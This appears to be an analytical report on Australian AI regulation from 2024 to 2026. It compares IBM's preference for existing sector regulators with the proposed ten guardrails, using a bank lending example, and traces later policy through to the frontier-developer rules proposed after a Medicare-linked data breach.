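| Ordinary applications | Strict duties for high-risk uses, light ones for the rest | Guardrails for high-risk uses only |
| General-purpose models | Focus on deployers | Guardrails for all such models, with a narrower scope under discussion |
| Developers' duties | Disclosure and liability, after asking the EU in 2021 to spare suppliers of pre-trained models the main duties | Testing, data management, disclosure, records and conformity assessment |
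| Checks before release | Companies assess themselves and keep auditable records | Conformity assessment by the developer, a third party or government |
| People affected | Explanations of significant decisions, but no right to sue under the new AI rules | Notice and an internal complaints process, with existing legal rights unchanged |
| Banned uses | Supported the EU's list | Asked the public whether to ban any |
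| Enforcement | Existing regulators | Existing regulators, with an AI regulator as well under an AI Act |

The disagreement about general-purpose models is the most important, because it determines whether a developer has duties before anybody has chosen a use.

### A bank that uses a language model

Suppose an Australian bank subscribes to a large language model that an American company trained and runs on its own servers. The bank gives it loan applications from individuals. The model recommends whether to approve each one, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

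Both schemes would probably treat this as high-risk. Montgomery used credit decisions as an example of high risk, and Krishna listed bias in lending among the serious consequences of AI in his Inquirer Business article. Under IBM's 2020 criteria, though, the loan officer's role would lower the risk somewhat. The department's principle on legal effects mentions access to finance, and the EU's list includes AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness. A loan to a company is a less clear case, since the principle and the EU item both concern effects on individuals.

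Under IBM's 2020 framework, the bank is an "owner" because it operates the system commercially. The American company is a "provider" of the tool, but it seems to be an owner too, because it trained the model and still runs it. Under the guardrails, the American company is a developer and the bank is a deployer.

| Task | IBM's 2020 framework | Ten guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Both companies | Developer for the model and its foreseeable uses, bank for its own lending |
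| Test before launch | Both, with more of the duty on owners | Developer |
| Monitor after launch | Mainly whoever operates the system | Both |
| Tell applicants about the AI | Bank | Bank |
| Help an applicant who is refused | Bank explains the decision | Bank handles complaints and gives enough information to contest the decision |
| Describe the model's limits | Developer, through documentation for users | Developer |
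| Report failures to the developer | Not among IBM's five duties | Bank |
| Certify compliance | Voluntary | Developer, with a new assessment if the bank retrains the model |

The guardrails are weak on testing because the department asks deployers, such as the bank, to monitor the system but does not explicitly ask them to test it before launch. The developer can test its model for bias in general, but it does not have the bank's applicants or lending policy. The bank could run a much better test by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. IBM's framework is better on this point because it calls for the bank to test.

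The department's definition of a developer might fix this, because it includes anyone who adapts or combines AI models and applications. A bank that built the model into its own loan software could be a developer too, with a duty to test. The department asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before becoming a developer. A regulator might also decide that the bank's duty to manage the risks of its own use requires a test.

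But the guardrails would require the American company to examine its training data for bias, keep records of where the data came from and tell the bank about the model's limitations. The bank can't examine the data or record its origins itself. IBM's 2020 paper recommended similar records and documentation but no new legal duty to test for bias, so under its proposals neither company would necessarily have broken a law by skipping the tests.

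The choice of legal option matters most for the American company. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) already regulates the bank's conduct. ASIC commissioner Alan Kirkland said in Insurance News' *No ‘regulatory void’ around AI harms, watchdog says* that existing law was "quite well equipped", citing anti-discrimination requirements, licensing rules and the duty to do business honestly and fairly. These laws would help an applicant whom the bank treated unfairly, but they mainly govern how financial firms behave, not how a software company in another country trains a model.

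Of the three options, only an AI Act was designed to put duties directly on that company. If Australia had relied on existing financial law, as Montgomery's remarks suggest, the bank would have had to negotiate for information about the training data and the developer's tests. A major bank might have managed that, but a small credit union would have had much less bargaining power.

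## What became of the guardrails, 2025 to 2026

Australia has not legislated the ten guardrails. After the consultation closed on 4 October 2024, a Senate committee recommended an AI Act and the Productivity Commission advised against one. The government relied on existing law for most of the next two years. In November 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into a health data portal, the government proposed a new regulator for frontier developers.

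### The case for an AI Act and the case against it

The Australian Senate had set up a select committee on the adoption of AI in March 2024. The committee's *Final report* (2024), published that November, recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses across the whole economy, the most ambitious of the industry department's three options. The Act would define high-risk uses through principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples. The committee wanted the list to explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models.

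That last recommendation is awkward, because a language model is not a use. Read literally, it would make every such model high-risk, however small. Few proposals could be further from IBM's position. The committee's Coalition members, then in opposition, were also more cautious. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wanted any AI policy to protect national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

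The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, had made the case against an AI Act a month earlier. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) recommends a procedure for each risk:

1. Check whether existing laws and regulators already deal with the risk adequately. If they do, no new rule is needed.
2. If they don't, clarify or amend those laws, and give the regulators enough money and training.
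3. If a gap remains, consider a new rule, but introduce it only if the benefits exceed the costs.

The Commission concluded that this procedure ruled out an AI Act, which would overlap with existing rules and leave courts to work out what its terms meant in fields as different as competition law and healthcare. The department had worried that agencies left to reform their own laws might not treat AI as a priority. The Commission replied that governments control those priorities and can fund regulators properly. The policy therefore works only if governments keep funding it.

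Its best argument is that a regulator should measure an AI system's risk against what would happen without the system. The benchmark for a self-driving car would then be a competent human driver, not a world without road deaths. A diagnostic tool that makes some mistakes might still improve care in a remote town without a doctor. The guardrails paper's principles covered the severity and likelihood of harm, but a regulator could easily have applied them without making that comparison.

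The Commission was less convincing about general-purpose models. It thought rules based on hypothetical harms would be either ineffective or too restrictive, and preferred to wait and deal with real risks as they emerged. Waiting is sensible if the harm can be undone. The Commission noted that existing negligence and consumer law may be enough where harms are "reversible and compensable", which suggests they may not be enough for a catastrophe.

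The Commission also argued that Australia should usually adopt international AI rules instead of inventing its own, since it imports most of the technology. This is a good reason to avoid unusual local rules, but the EU had already legislated duties for developers of general-purpose models. Copying those duties would have followed the Commission's advice on international rules, though not its advice to wait.

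In an interim report in August 2025, the Commission asked the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, also called for an analysis of those gaps that year, but by then the programme had effectively stopped.

### The National AI Plan

The government settled the matter for a while in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention mandatory guardrails. It states that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, describes those laws as largely technology-neutral, and leaves each regulator responsible for harms in its own field.

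The nearest replacement for the guardrails is voluntary guidance from the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI. The guidance sets out six "essential practices" for organisations. The centre also produced advice on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content, which the guardrails would have required by law.

The plan did include changes to particular laws. The government was considering restrictions on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. It had also ruled out a copyright exception that would have let AI companies mine protected works for data. A Treasury review of consumer law had found that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for other goods and services, and suggested only minor clarifications. Each department was checking its own laws, which is roughly the Commission's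 procedure.

The plan also created the AI Safety Institute to study "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which are the effects on people when somebody uses it. The institute tests frontier models, advises ministers and existing regulators, and works with similar institutes abroad. According to the Australian Government (2026), it has A$29.8 million over four years and "will not be a regulator".

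Fixing a problem with a model is therefore a long process. Existing regulators report gaps in the law to the institute, the institute advises ministers, and ministers then have to persuade Parliament to act. In the meantime, if the problem is in the training of an overseas model, there may be no regulator who can order the developer to change anything, and the institute can't fill that gap itself.

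### The government's reply to the Senate

The government responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than a year after the committee reported. It grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each one. On the proposed AI Act, it repeated that existing law is the foundation and listed work already under way. This amounts to a refusal, though the government also called a "comprehensive regulatory approach" essential.

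A small part of the guardrails' transparency requirements survived in privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what kinds of personal information those decisions use (Australian Government, 2026).

This is much weaker than the guardrails, which would have required notice of AI's role in a particular decision and a way to challenge it. A privacy policy only tells customers who read it what the organisation does in general. In 2022 a review of the Act proposed a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the government was still considering this in 2026.

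In its response, the government also promised a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, following the royal commission on Robodebt. The framework will be technology-neutral, so it should cover another scheme like Robodebt whether or not it uses AI.

### New standards and their critics

In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that a new Office of AI in his department would draft national standards for AI. Information Age reported that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. Much of the plan concerned data centres, whose developers would have to underwrite new power generation.

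Later that month, ministers published a separate list of safety priorities. As Fraser (2026) describes it, the list included:

- a digital duty of care;
- consultation on more privacy reform;
- safety at work;
- consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set what each customer pays;
- the framework for automated decisions in government.

The digital duty of care would require technology companies to have systems to prevent a range of online harms. It is an ex ante rule, so the government had not given up on such rules. By November the bill had reached a committee. The committee's report, the Australian Senate's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covers the bill's provisions, including risk assessments and complaint processes. The guardrails also included both, but the bill is about online safety and would do little for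 someone refused a loan by a bank's software.

Some critics thought these measures did too little, and others thought they did too much. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, told SBS that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers and was just "a single door" in the prime minister's office. He wanted an independent AI regulator, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times. An article published by ADM+S called the standards and the office a good starting point, but called for much more work on deceptive deepfakes, unsafe health apps and threats to public security. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said the office would add bureaucracy and slow AI adoption.

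Albanese answered that setting its own standards would make Australia more attractive to international investors. This addresses Taylor's point better than Shoebridge's. On existing law, the National AI Plan argued that the government's approach was flexible and used regulators' existing expertise, and promised that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

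### The Medicare breach and the new regulator

The government had to act on that promise within a year. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a June breach of a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government commissioned a rapid review. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) notes that Parliament had already set up a joint select committee on AI on 20 August. The breach became an urgent matter for the committee.

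The committee sent Albanese its early advice in October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

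On 10 November Albanese announced legislation for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches.

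Some of these duties resemble the guardrails on security and testing, but they are stricter and narrower. In 2024 the department had left open the possibility that developers would certify their own systems, while the new rules would require an independent evaluation of the model. A company that sells CV-scanning software would have no duties under the new rules unless it also counted as a frontier developer.

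The notification duty addresses an obvious problem, since three months passed between the breach and its disclosure. How much time the duty would have saved depends on when OpenAI found out. The legislation will also have to define a frontier company, which will be difficult without a technical threshold of the kind the Productivity Commission and IBM both dislike.

The joint committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. They include a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and a safety regulator like the one Albanese had announced. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the recommendations are law yet.

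In early December 2026, then, the main measures stand as follows.

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Ten guardrails for high-risk AI | Not law, and absent from both the plan's safety chapter and the 2026 reply to the Senate |
| High-risk uses such as lending and hiring | Existing law and regulators, plus voluntary guidance |
| Automated decisions | Disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 |
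| Online harms | Digital duty of care bill, which a Senate committee examined in November |
| Frontier models | Binding duties and a regulator announced, but not yet law |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests models and gives advice, with no regulatory role |

### How much of this IBM had asked for

IBM wanted Australia to rely on existing regulators, and Australia has done so for lending, hiring and most other uses. The National AI Plan describes regulators as "best placed to assess AI uses and harms in their specific sectors". Montgomery had told Capital Brief much the same thing.

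But precision regulation also meant strict duties for dangerous uses, such as the impact assessments Montgomery wanted the US Congress to require. Australia has no general requirement of that kind, so its law is weaker in this respect than the one IBM recommended to Congress.

The November proposal departs from IBM's position in the other direction. It would impose duties on developers based on the kind of model they build, before anyone has chosen a use for it, and it would create a new regulator. Montgomery's remarks to Capital Brief don't quite rule out a regulator for frontier companies alone. Still, the government has dropped the half of its 2024 proposals that mostly resembled IBM's advice and kept a version of the half IBM disagreed with.

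That makes it unlikely that IBM had much influence on the result. If it had, the result would probably reflect some of the positions that set IBM apart from other companies, such as support for compulsory impact assessments. The government instead adopted the preference for existing law that industry groups in general had expressed in 2023. The Productivity Commission shared that preference and had far better access to ministers. Its submission on the guardrails refers to the industry department's paper, a working paper from a forum of Australian regulators and its own earlier research, but not to IBM.

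The dates also weaken the case for IBM's influence. The Commission had published its framework for regulating AI in January 2024, months before Montgomery's interview. IBM may well have shared its views in private meetings, and its 2023 submission was one of hundreds. IBM probably added a little support to an already popular position, but there is no public evidence that it changed a decision.

IBM seems not to have changed its view. In 2026, Krishna made the same argument about sector regulators to FOX Business while discussing American policy.
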